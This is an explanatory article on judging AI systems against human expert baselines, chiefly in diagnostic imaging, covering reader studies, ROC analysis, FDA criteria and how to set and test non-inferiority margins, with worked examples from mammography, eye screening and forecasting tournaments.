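# Human performance baselines as acceptance criteria for AI systems

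## What it means to accept an AI system because it matches human experts

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that an AI system also takes. Regulators, hospitals and AI developers use such baselines to judge whether a system is good enough to approve or deploy and, in safety work, whether it is capable enough to be dangerous. An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that the system must reach. Diagnostic medicine has decades of experience with both, because software that interprets medical images can obviously be compared with the doctors who already do that job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, first approved a cervical smear slide reader containing neural networks in 1995, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and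 colleagues, 2023).

If a company says its software reads mammograms (breast X-rays) "as well as a radiologist", a hospital needs more information before it can act on the claim. It needs to know whether the radiologists were breast specialists, generalists or trainees, and whether they had the patient's earlier scans and history, as they would at work, or only the image. It also needs to know which mammograms they read, since any reader would do well on a set of obvious tumors and perfectly clean scans, and who decided which ones showed cancer. A reader can err by missing a cancer or by calling back a healthy woman, so the hospital needs to know what the company measured, and how much worse the software could have done and still counted as performing "as well as" a radiologist. Two companies could make the same claim with different answers to all of these questions, and one product could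 be much better than the other.

### How a reader study works

The standard way to get answers is a reader study. A reader is a person who interprets cases, usually a radiologist or other doctor, and in a reader study several of them, often along with an AI system, judge cases whose true status the investigators know. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, describes the procedure in detail. In outline it goes like this:

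1. The investigators write a protocol before anyone reads a case. It states the hypothesis, the measure of performance, the result that will count as success, and the reasons for the chosen number of cases and readers.
2. They collect cases that played no part in building the software. Where a disease is rare, they often include more diseased cases than a clinic would see, a practice called enrichment.
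3. They establish the true status of each case from a reference standard, meaning the evidence they will take as the truth: a biopsy, a later examination, or the judgment of other clinicians. (Those clinicians should not also be readers in the study. Disputes over the reference standard get a section of their own below.)
4. They recruit readers who resemble the software's future users and train them on practice cases from outside the test.
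5. The readers work through the cases in random order. For each case a reader can first make the decision a clinic needs, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rate how suspicious the case looks on a finer scale. If readers see the same cases in two separate sessions, FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they forget them.
6. The investigators score the judgments against the reference standard and calculate performance, with a margin of error.

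The margin of error has to account for chance in the selection of both patients and doctors, since a different sample might have included harder cases or better doctors. Multi-reader multi-case studies account for both, and they get the most statistical power from a given number of cases when every doctor reads every case.

Such studies are good at comparing two ways of reading the same images, but much less good at establishing how well doctors perform in general. Petrick and colleagues, who work at FDA, point out that readers in these studies often see only the images, without the history and other tests they would have in a clinic, and that enrichment makes disease far more common than usual. Investigators accept this because it sharpens the comparison, but it means that comparing a human score from one study with a machine's score from another gives weak evidence about which is better.

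### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. Most software produces a score, and someone must choose the score at which a case counts as positive. The invented figures below are for a program that gives each of 500 mammograms a suspicion score from 1 to 4. Of the 500 women, 100 have cancer.

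| Suspicion score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Sensitivity if this score and above count as positive | Specificity at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 25 | 60 | 85% | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 120 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 100% | 0% |

At a threshold of 4, the program misses 40 cancers and raises 20 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the missed cancers to 15 but raises the false alarms to 80. At 2, the same program misses only 5 cancers, but the hospital calls half of all the healthy women.

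A radiologist reads the same 500 mammograms with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%. With its threshold at 3, the program has the higher sensitivity and finds 5 more cancers, so its maker could truthfully advertise that it "detects more cancers than a radiologist". It also produces 80 false alarms to the radiologist's 48. We cannot tell from sensitivity alone whether this radiologist is better than the program or merely more reluctant to call patients back.

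A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve helps with this by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) at every threshold. If the program's points are joined with straight lines, its specificity at the radiologist's sensitivity of 80% would be about 83%, five points lower than hers. So the radiologist is the better reader in this example, and the advertisement is misleading even though its claims are true.

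The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole plot in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The table gives 40,000 possible pairs of a woman with cancer and a woman without. The woman with cancer has the higher score in 32,800 pairs and the same score in 4,900, so the AUC is 0.88. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. However, AUC gives weight to thresholds no clinic would use, so two systems with equal AUCs can differ considerably at the threshold a clinic does use. FDA recommends including a measure based on the ROC curve in the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity calculated from the readers' explicit decisions rather than derived afterwards from their ratings.

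### A fixed performance goal

"As good as an expert" can refer to any of three different rules for accepting a system. The simplest is a fixed performance goal, which requires the system to reach a preset sensitivity and specificity but need not involve a direct comparison with humans.

The eye-screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, won authorization this way. It detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, without a doctor reviewing the photographs. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Office staff with no experience photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took a wider set of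 images, and three experienced graders at a reading center in Wisconsin decided by majority vote who had more than mild disease. The goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. Of the 819 participants with complete results, the system flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. From these counts, the planned statistical model estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA then authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI to be authorized in any field of medicine.

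The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it and from the results until the data were final. The trial did not establish that sensitivity was at least 85%, which was the goal. The formal statistical test was against lower figures, requiring the investigators to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which excludes 75% but not a true sensitivity a few points under 85%. Forty participants also lacked a complete reference grading. When the investigators assumed that the system had been wrong about all forty, sensitivity came out at 80.7%, with an interval that ended at 84.2%. Even this pessimistic case passes the formal test. The evidence for specificity is stronger,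 since its whole interval lies above 82.5%.

An almost identical version of the system had earlier reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop to the test, which used less practiced photographers, patients who had not been selected the way laboratory studies typically select them, and a reference standard built from richer images than the system received. The difficulty of meeting a fixed goal of 85% therefore depends on the trial.

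The Wisconsin graders supplied the right answers, so they were not a comparison group for the system. Abràmoff and colleagues mention ophthalmologists' performance only when discussing the result. They note that in earlier studies, board-certified ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those figures support the paper's conclusion that the system brings "specialty-level diagnostics" to primary care. However, they come from other patients, and the paper does not give the corresponding specificities, so the ophthalmologists may have been less accurate or may have been stricter about what they called disease.

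This kind of human baseline helps people interpret a score but plays no part in the decision. If the ophthalmologists had averaged 95%, IDx-DR would still have met its goals, though the term "specialty-level" would have been hard to justify. Researchers still test eye-screening systems against expert graders. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer system with multi-expert review at a reading center in three trials with over 1,200 patients.

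### A comparison with humans on the same cases

The human score does decide whether a system is accepted if the system must do as well as human readers on the same cases. Most people probably have this rule in mind when they hear "as good as a radiologist". Using the same cases ensures that neither side has easier patients. But the human score now sets the standard, so a careless choice of readers, or a test that handicaps them, lowers what the system must achieve. Investigators must also state how large a shortfall they will tolerate, which the next section covers under non-inferiority testing.

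In August 2026, FDA raised the possibility of applying this rule to devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a passage quoted by the news site DHInsights, the agency might compare such a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", two standards that could differ greatly. The paper proposes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

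### Proof that humans do better with the system

For the software covered by its 2022 guidance, FDA instead asks for evidence that readers perform better with the software than without it. The human baseline is the same kind of doctor, working unaided. A binding regulation on medical image analyzers requires makers to show that the device "improves reader performance" in the population it is meant for, and the guidance only recommends ways to show this. FDA considers ordinary reading without the software to be generally the most relevant comparator, but it also allows others, such as double reading by two clinicians or a direct comparison with a similar device already on the market.

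This rule concerns assisted use, while the two before it usually concern standalone performance, which is how the system does with no human using its output. A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, software that is excellent at spotting tiny calcium deposits but very bad at finding large masses would do much worse than a radiologist if tested alone, yet it could be very useful to a radiologist, who sees the large masses anyway. Conversely, software with a better AUC than any doctor does no good if doctors ignore its marks, or if it makes so many that they stop looking at them. FDA accordingly lists the number of marks, their size and shape, and when they appear among the things that may affect the result.

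The design of the comparison can also make the software seem more helpful than it is. In a sequential study, the reader judges each case without the software, then immediately judges it again with the software's marks displayed. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time spent on the case, and a reader who knows that help is coming may be less thorough the first time. In the alternative, a crossover study, readers see half the cases with the software and half without it, then swap the halves in a later session. This cancels out differences between the sessions but adds random variation.

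The guidance covers software that detects and marks possible abnormalities, but not software that diagnoses them or sorts urgent scans to the front of the queue. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that the rules for diagnostic software include essentially the same requirement to improve reader performance, and that none of these rules explicitly requires a multi-reader study to prove it.

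As of July 2026, FDA still listed the September 2022 text as final. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had petitioned to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from FDA's review before sale, but the agency refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* sets out the agency's reasons, which bear on how far to trust a maker's own claims of good performance. FDA had looked back at every device it cleared in one category of such software over several years. It had put all of those applications on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, and many came from companies that already had a similar product authorized. The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty system in use. When software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor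 often cannot tell whether the flag is right without a biopsy.

### The same comparison for general AI models

Developers of general AI models make comparisons of this kind whenever they publish a model's score on exam questions or programming tasks next to a score for human experts. In most cases no decision depends on the human score, which helps readers interpret the model's, much like the ophthalmologists' figures in the IDx-DR paper. It becomes an acceptance criterion once somebody commits in advance to act on it. FDA's discussion paper goes some way toward this for medical uses. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes the FDA's proposed scheme as modeled on the training and licensing of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions, and objects that the discussion paper never explains how a maker should arrive at the acceptance criteria.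 Safety evaluations of general models also use expert performance, but there a developer may want to show that the model performs worse than the experts, because the task is dangerous.

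## Proving "as good as": superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

Suppose an AI system finds 88% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, and radiologists reading the same set find 90% on average. A hospital cares about the difference d, the AI's performance minus the radiologists', across all the patients it will see, which a study can only estimate. Here the estimate is −2 percentage points, with a confidence interval around it. Whether this supports the claim that the AI is "as good as a radiologist" depends on the hypothesis the investigators set out to test and how wide the interval is.

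### The hypotheses and the decision rule

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis. Investigators reject it and accept the alternative hypothesis only if the data are hard to reconcile with the null, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to establish the alternative. In most tests, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference. That suits someone who claims an improvement, but not someone who claims that a system is no worse, because a study could then appear to support the claim just by failing to detect a difference.

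*Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* (Chen, Petrick and Sahiner, 2012) explains how to adapt the standard analysis of reader studies to such claims. The first adjustment is to restate the hypotheses, which requires a non-inferiority margin, δ, the largest acceptable shortfall against the comparator.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | The claim succeeds if the confidence interval for d lies |
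|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the AI is better | d ≤ 0 | d > 0 | wholly above 0 |
| Non-inferiority: the AI is not unacceptably worse | d ≤ −δ | d > −δ | wholly above −δ |
| Equivalence: the AI is neither much worse nor much better | d ≤ −δ or d ≥ δ | −δ < d < δ | wholly between −δ and δ |

For non-inferiority, only the lower end of the interval matters. With a margin of 5 points, the AI that scored 2 points below the radiologists is non-inferior if the interval runs from −4.5 to 0.5. If the study was smaller and the interval runs from −6 to 2, it is not, although the scores are the same. With the usual 95% interval, an AI that is really 5 points worse has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. Investigators in the IDx-DR eye-screening trial used the same reasoning with a fixed number instead of a human score. They had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

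Non-inferiority has no upper limit, so an AI that is far better than the radiologists is also non-inferior. Equivalence rules out a large difference in either direction, and Chen, Petrick and Sahiner show that testing for it is identical to running two non-inferiority tests, one in each direction. Acceptance tests for diagnostic systems will normally use non-inferiority, because nobody would reject a system for being too accurate. Equivalence makes more sense for software that marks exams, for example, where a mark that is too high is as bad as one that is too low.

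A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a one-sided superiority test, as *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) points out. That paper, which concerns medical treatments, describes the margin as what an investigator will give up in return for other benefits, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) similarly recommends non-inferiority testing for a new AI model that is simpler or cheaper than an existing one, and uses the same rule about the lower confidence limit. The next section discusses how large δ should be.

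### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Many claims that an AI matches human experts rest instead on an ordinary test for a difference. The investigators get a p-value above 0.05, report "no significant difference", and conclude that the two perform equally well.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. A high p-value can mean that the true difference is small, but it can also mean that the study was too small to detect a large one. For example, if a radiologist found all of five cancers and an AI found three of another five, the difference would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that the AI was as good as the radiologist.

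Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, work through a more realistic case. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other. The p-value was 0.0517, so the difference was not significant by the usual convention. However, the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the data were compatible both with no difference and with one kind of scan being better by almost 9 points of AUC. Reporting the two as "equivalent" would have badly misrepresented this result.

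This is visible in the interval but not in the p-value, so Chen, Petrick and Sahiner sensibly want the interval reported with any conclusion drawn from the test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses the label "no difference detected" when the interval contains zero but fails the tests for superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence. It does not allow this inconclusive result to be read as evidence that the two methods are alike.

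If "no significant difference" counted as proof of equality, a company could also most easily prove that its product matched a radiologist by testing it on very few patients. Non-inferiority testing reverses this incentive, because a small study produces a wide confidence interval, which is more likely to extend past the margin allowed for non-inferiority.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an AI and a group of radiologists each read a separate set of 100 cancers and find 90% of them. (For simplicity, this ignores differences between radiologists.) The standard error of each score, a measure of how much it is likely to vary by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −8.3 to 8.3 points. Because the interval extends below −5, the AI fails a non-inferiority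 test with a 5-point margin, even though its score is identical to the radiologists'.

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the width of the interval, so with 400 cancers on each side it shrinks to about ±4.2 points and the AI passes.

The 400 refers to cancers, not mammograms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covered two London screening centers, where the original screening had found 352 cancers among 45,602 women. At that rate, investigators would need about 52,000 women to get 400 cancers, unless they enriched the sample with cancer cases.

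Even 400 is optimistic, because it assumes that the two scores come out exactly equal. If the AI and the radiologists are equally good, chance will still put the AI behind in about half of all studies. In this example, the AI fails if it is more than about 0.8 points behind, so an equally good AI would pass only about 65% of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, takes about 565 cancers on each side.

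Investigators can reduce the number of cases they need by choosing a wider margin or accepting a greater risk of error. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy*, which compares one X-ray view of each breast with the usual two, did both. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, a margin of 10 points and a one-sided 95% limit, it calculated a need for 112 cancers, or 373 patients if 30% had cancer as expected. With that limit, a method that is really 10 points worse has a 5% chance of passing. A 97.5% limit would reduce the chance to 2.5%, but the same formula would then require about 142 cancers. Keeping the 95% limit and narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 445.

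A better way to reduce the number of cases needed is to have the AI and the radiologists read the same ones. Some cancers are harder for everyone to detect, and this shared difficulty then cancels out of the difference. Suppose an AI and a radiologist read the same 200 cancers and miss 20 each, including 14 that both miss. Each then misses 6 that the other catches. Only these 12 disagreements add to the uncertainty, so the standard error of the difference is √12 / 200, or 1.7 points. The interval is about ±3.4 points, which is within a 5-point margin. With separate sets of 200 cancers, it would be ±5.9 points and exceed the margin. Pairing helps more when the errors overlap more, and it would not narrow the interval at all if the AI's misses were unrelated to the radiologist's.

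Warren and colleagues gained considerable precision by comparing two screening processes on the same cases. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and at the two centers studied, another pair of readers arbitrated disagreements (one center also sent them the cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman). The investigators compared this process with one in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Sensitivity was 48.0% with two humans and 49.2% with the AI. Both figures are low because the 723 cancers in the analysis included many that appeared only in the following three years or so. The difference was 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2. If each process had been tested on a separate set of 723 cancers, the interval would have been more than twice as wide. The results of the two processes overlapped unusually heavily because both used the same first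 reader's decisions. For the same reason, the study evaluates an AI working with humans and does not show that the AI matches a radiologist alone.

The number of human readers matters as well. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a new study like the MRI one would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC. It would need 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, because adding cases does not reduce the variation between readers.

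### The PERFORMS comparison

People who read mammograms for England's National Health Service must regularly take a test called PERFORMS, which consists of 60 difficult examinations. Chen, Taib and Darker (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, gave two of these tests to a commercial system from Lunit and compared its results with those of 552 human readers. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), 315 of the readers were radiologists. Most of the others were radiographers trained to read mammograms. The 120 examinations included 70 breasts with cancer.

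The AI's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.88, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). At Lunit's recommended threshold, the AI's sensitivity was 84% and the readers' was 90%, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.34). The AI's specificity was significantly higher, at 89% compared with 76% (p = 0.003).

The study had 552 readers but only 70 cancers, which limits how precisely it can estimate sensitivity. The AI found about 59 of the cancers and the average reader about 63. Treating these as results from separate samples gives a rough 95% interval for d of −17 to 5 points, and the reported p-value implies a similar one. So the AI might find slightly more cancers than the readers do, or it might miss 17 more in every hundred. It would fail a non-inferiority test even with a margin of 15 points.

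The study's test sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. They had sized the study to detect an odds ratio of 3.5. If human readers miss 10% of cancers, that corresponds to an AI that misses 28%. They nevertheless concluded that the AI's performance was "comparable with that of the average human reader."

The investigators also tried other thresholds. The AI's sensitivity was 91% when they set the threshold to match the readers' specificity, and its specificity was 77% when they matched the readers' sensitivity. These figures are weaker evidence of equality than they appear, because with 70 cancers the interval for sensitivity still extends nearly 10 points on each side. They also depend on a threshold of about 3 on the AI's scale of 0 to 100, instead of the recommended 10 or so, and the investigators could find that threshold only by looking at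 the results. A hospital using the recommended setting would not get those figures.

The caveat about equivalence largely disappeared as the result spread. The press release gave the 91% and 77% but not the 84%, and quoted Chen as saying the study was "strong supporting evidence" that AI can perform as well as human readers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the caveat, but Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* said the AI had "tied" the readers. Three years later, *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* cited the absence of a significant difference in AUC as an example of AI approaching or matching specialized radiologists.

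Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared the same version of the software with 1,258 readers on ten PERFORMS tests that included 318 cancerous breasts. (Lunit funded the work but had no part in producing it.) The AUC was 0.942 for the AI and 0.878 for the humans, a significant difference, although the gap was only slightly larger than the one in 2023. The 2023 study, which found no significant difference in AUC, was therefore probably too small to detect a real difference in the AI's favor.

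Sensitivity at the recommended threshold was 88.7% for the AI and 87.5% for the average reader (p = 0.62). Based on the counts of detected cancers, 282 and 278, a rough interval for the difference is −4 to 6 points. That would pass a 5-point non-inferiority margin but not a 5-point equivalence test. The later study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the AI does not find many fewer cancers than the readers on these tests, while the earlier one gives almost none. The p-values alone would not show this contrast, because the difference in sensitivity was non-significant in both studies.

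### A near-tie between forecasters and bots

The same issue arises in comparisons of general AI systems with human experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters assign probabilities to future events. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into a team forecast and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question in one tournament (p = 0.935). This result does not establish that the two teams forecast equally well.

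We can work out the interval from those two numbers. A p-value of 0.935 means the gap was about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the bots' score minus the professionals' is therefore about −6.6 to 6.1. The table compares this interval with the ones Metaculus published for two earlier tournaments.

| Tournament | Bots minus professionals | 95% interval | Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? | With a 7-point margin? |
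|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | No | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No | Yes |

The summer result would support a claim that the bots are no more than 7 points worse than the professionals, and even a claim of equivalence within 7 points. It would not support either claim with a margin of 5 points or less. Seven points is a meaningful difference, about a third of the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025. The 2025 interval lies far below both 2026 intervals, so the improvement since then is real.

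The gap was smaller in summer than in spring, but the spring result is better evidence that the bots are close to the professionals because its interval is narrower. Metaculus wrote that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie", and reported that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger amounts. The two groups were therefore close in average score, but someone who cared about who gave the better forecast on a typical question would conclude that the professionals were ahead. The interval also reflects only the chance involved in which questions came up, and ten other professionals might have done better or worse.

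The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about a different test. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute takes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. The overlap is a reasonable argument against concluding that AI is better, but it is weak evidence of parity because intervals overlap more easily when there is less data. Showing parity would require a confidence interval for the difference between AI and human scores, and a stated margin for how large a difference still counts as parity. The human scores also come from forecasts last collected in 2024, which the institute extrapolates to newer questions.

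### Testing for superiority afterwards, and fixing the rules first

An investigator who has shown that an AI is non-inferior may then test whether it is superior, using the same data and the same interval. This second test does not raise the risk of a false positive, as a second test normally would, because any interval that lies wholly above zero also lies above −δ. An AI therefore cannot pass the superiority test without also passing the non-inferiority test.

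An investigator can test for both non-inferiority and superiority without a stricter standard for the second test, because the total risk of a false claim never exceeds about 2.5%. If the AI is worse than the humans by δ or more, both claims are false, but making either one requires a confidence interval entirely above −δ, which happens at most about 2.5% of the time. If the AI is worse by less than δ, or exactly as good, non-inferiority is true and only a claim of superiority would be an error, which also happens at most about 2.5% of the time.

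Warren and colleagues report both non-inferiority and superiority results. They fixed a 5-point margin in advance, and the process with the AI was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity. It was not superior on either measure when they combined the two centers. At one center, specificity was superior, with a gain of 0.7 points and an interval from 0.3 to 1.1. The non-inferiority result may be more useful to a screening service, because the AI also cut initial human readings by 46%, although arbitrations rose by about half.

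A company whose product fails to prove superior can also fall back on a claim of non-inferiority, provided that the margin was in the protocol from the start. It cannot choose the margin after seeing the result, because every interval passes some margin. The bots' interval in the spring tournament ended at −4.87, so someone who had seen that result could set the margin at 5 points to make them pass, and then raise it to 7 points after the summer tournament for the same reason. The 2.5% guarantee holds only if −δ is chosen independently of the data.

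The same applies to the choice of measure, threshold and comparison group. From the PERFORMS data alone, one could report that the AI was 6 points less sensitive than human readers, 1 point more sensitive, or 13 points more specific, depending on the threshold and the measure. All three results accurately describe the same software on the same mammograms, so a protocol has to specify beforehand which one will determine whether the AI passes. It should also specify whether the AI must pass on every measure or only on one. Requiring it to pass on both sensitivity and specificity, as Warren and colleagues did, makes a false success less likely than accepting a pass on either.

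Margins can be fixed in advance outside medicine too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* registered a margin of 2 points of accuracy in advance for one comparison between AI methods and kept it for every later comparison of accuracy.

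## How large a shortfall to allow: choosing the margin

Fixing a margin in advance stops investigators from choosing one to suit their results, but it does not make the margin reasonable. A company that registered a margin of 30 percentage points could use sound statistics to show that software finding 65% of cancers was non-inferior to radiologists finding 90%. Someone has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable, because a statistical test cannot determine that.

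Drug regulators have the most experience choosing this margin. Their guidance does not bind the makers of AI systems, but much of its reasoning also applies to those systems.

### Keeping enough of the existing benefit

If a serious disease already has an effective treatment, it would be unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo, so investigators compare the new drug with the existing one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins for such trials. M1 is the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo, so a new drug that falls short by M1 or more may be no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that is clinically acceptable. It cannot exceed M1 and is usually smaller.

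FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval for that benefit was 2.1 points. FDA took the cautious figure of 2.1 as M1. It then decided that a new drug had to keep at least half that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and FDA approved the drug.

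The choice of one half was a clinical judgment. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft of the guidance. It argued that a new drug should only have to meet M1, which is enough to show that it beats a placebo. The choice is subjective, but without M2 a drug that saves almost nobody could replace one that saves two or three patients in every hundred. FDA replies that investigators leave out the placebo because patients should not lose the existing benefit, so it makes little sense to accept a drug that loses most of it.

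The same reasoning applies when AI replaces the second of two readers. Suppose one radiologist finds 84% of cancers and a pair finds 90%. The second reader adds 6 points, so M1 is 6. With a margin of 5 points, an AI could pass while adding little more than 1 point, and the hospital could find almost as many cancers with one radiologist and no AI. Keeping half of the second reader's contribution would require a margin of 3 points.

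Preserving a fraction of the benefit is much less useful when AI replaces the only reader. Screening finds no cancers if nobody reads the mammograms, so an AI that preserved half the benefit of a reader with 90% sensitivity would have a sensitivity of 45%, which no screening service would accept. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until May 2026, warns that a large benefit from the existing treatment does not make a large loss acceptable, and that investigators who set the margin as a fraction still have to consider what the loss would mean clinically.

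### Counting the extra errors

For a diagnostic test, choosing the margin means counting the extra errors it would allow. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer, close to the rate found by the original screening at the two London centers in the study of Google's AI. Losing 5 points of sensitivity would mean 4 more missed cancers, while losing 5 points of specificity would mean calling back 496 more healthy women.

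Investigators who use the same margin for sensitivity and specificity treat equal losses in the two as equally tolerable. In a population where 1 in 125 people has cancer, this implicitly counts one missed cancer as equal to 124 false alarms. That ratio may or may not be sensible, but it comes from the rarity of cancer and not from a judgment about harm. In a clinic where 20% of patients had cancer, the same margins would count a missed cancer as equal to only 4 false alarms.

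The margin can also depend on what patients or hospitals get in return for the shortfall, though the two agencies differ somewhat on this. FDA says a larger M2 may be justified if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. EMA does not let investigators widen the margin at the planning stage for advantages they only expect. It wants them to demonstrate the advantage first and then weigh it against any loss of effectiveness.

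EMA's approach seems safer for AI, since nearly every maker expects its product to save time. Replacing the second reader, for example, should halve the number of human readings. But in the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI could not process 8.7% of the women's mammograms, and it sent more cases to arbitration. The investigators estimated that total reading time fell by 36% at one center and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. These are large savings, but a margin based on the expected halving would have credited the AI with a larger saving than it delivered.

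EMA also says that investigators should not choose a margin because it is achievable. The temptation to do so is strong, since halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of cases a study needs. If no feasible trial could rule out a clinically important loss, EMA wants investigators to acknowledge that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

### Why five points can be a lot

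British studies of AI in breast screening have used a margin of 5 percentage points. In *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool to detect breast cancer*, Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) tested an unnamed product on mammograms from 26,000 women as a pilot for future evaluations in the National Health Service. They rejected 10 points, which they described as the traditional choice, as too large for breast screening. They chose 5, which they called "potentially still too large", and recommended that future evaluators first discuss what difference would be acceptable.

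They illustrated a 5-point difference with a fall in specificity from 92% to 87%, which raises false alarms from 8 to 13 per 100 healthy people, an increase of 63%. The table shows how much the effect of a 5-point difference depends on the comparator's starting value.

| Measure | Comparator | After losing 5 points | Errors per 100 people concerned | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 92% | 87% | 8 → 13 false alarms | 63% |
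| Specificity | 96.5% | 91.5% | 3.5 → 8.5 false alarms | 143% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85% | 10 → 15 missed cancers | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 43% | 52 → 57 missed cancers | 10% |

The specificity of 96.5% and the sensitivity of 48% come from the two human readers, after arbitration, in the study by Warren and colleagues. The study used the same 5-point margin for both measures, as earlier studies had. The process with AI passed on specificity, which was 0.3 points higher than with two humans (interval 0.0 to 0.6), so the generous margin did not affect the conclusion. But a process with a specificity of 92% would probably have passed too, even though it would have called back about 2,000 more of the 44,879 women without cancer. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they had enough healthy women to test a narrower margin for specificity, and suggest that future studies consider separate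 margins for the two measures.

The margin for sensitivity is harder to judge. In this study, a shortfall of 5 points equals a tenth of the cancers that the human process found, compared with about 6% if sensitivity had been 90%. But it would increase the number of missed cancers by only a tenth, because the study counted so many cancers that nobody found until later. The absolute number, about 36 of the 723 cancers in the study, is more useful to a screening service than either percentage.

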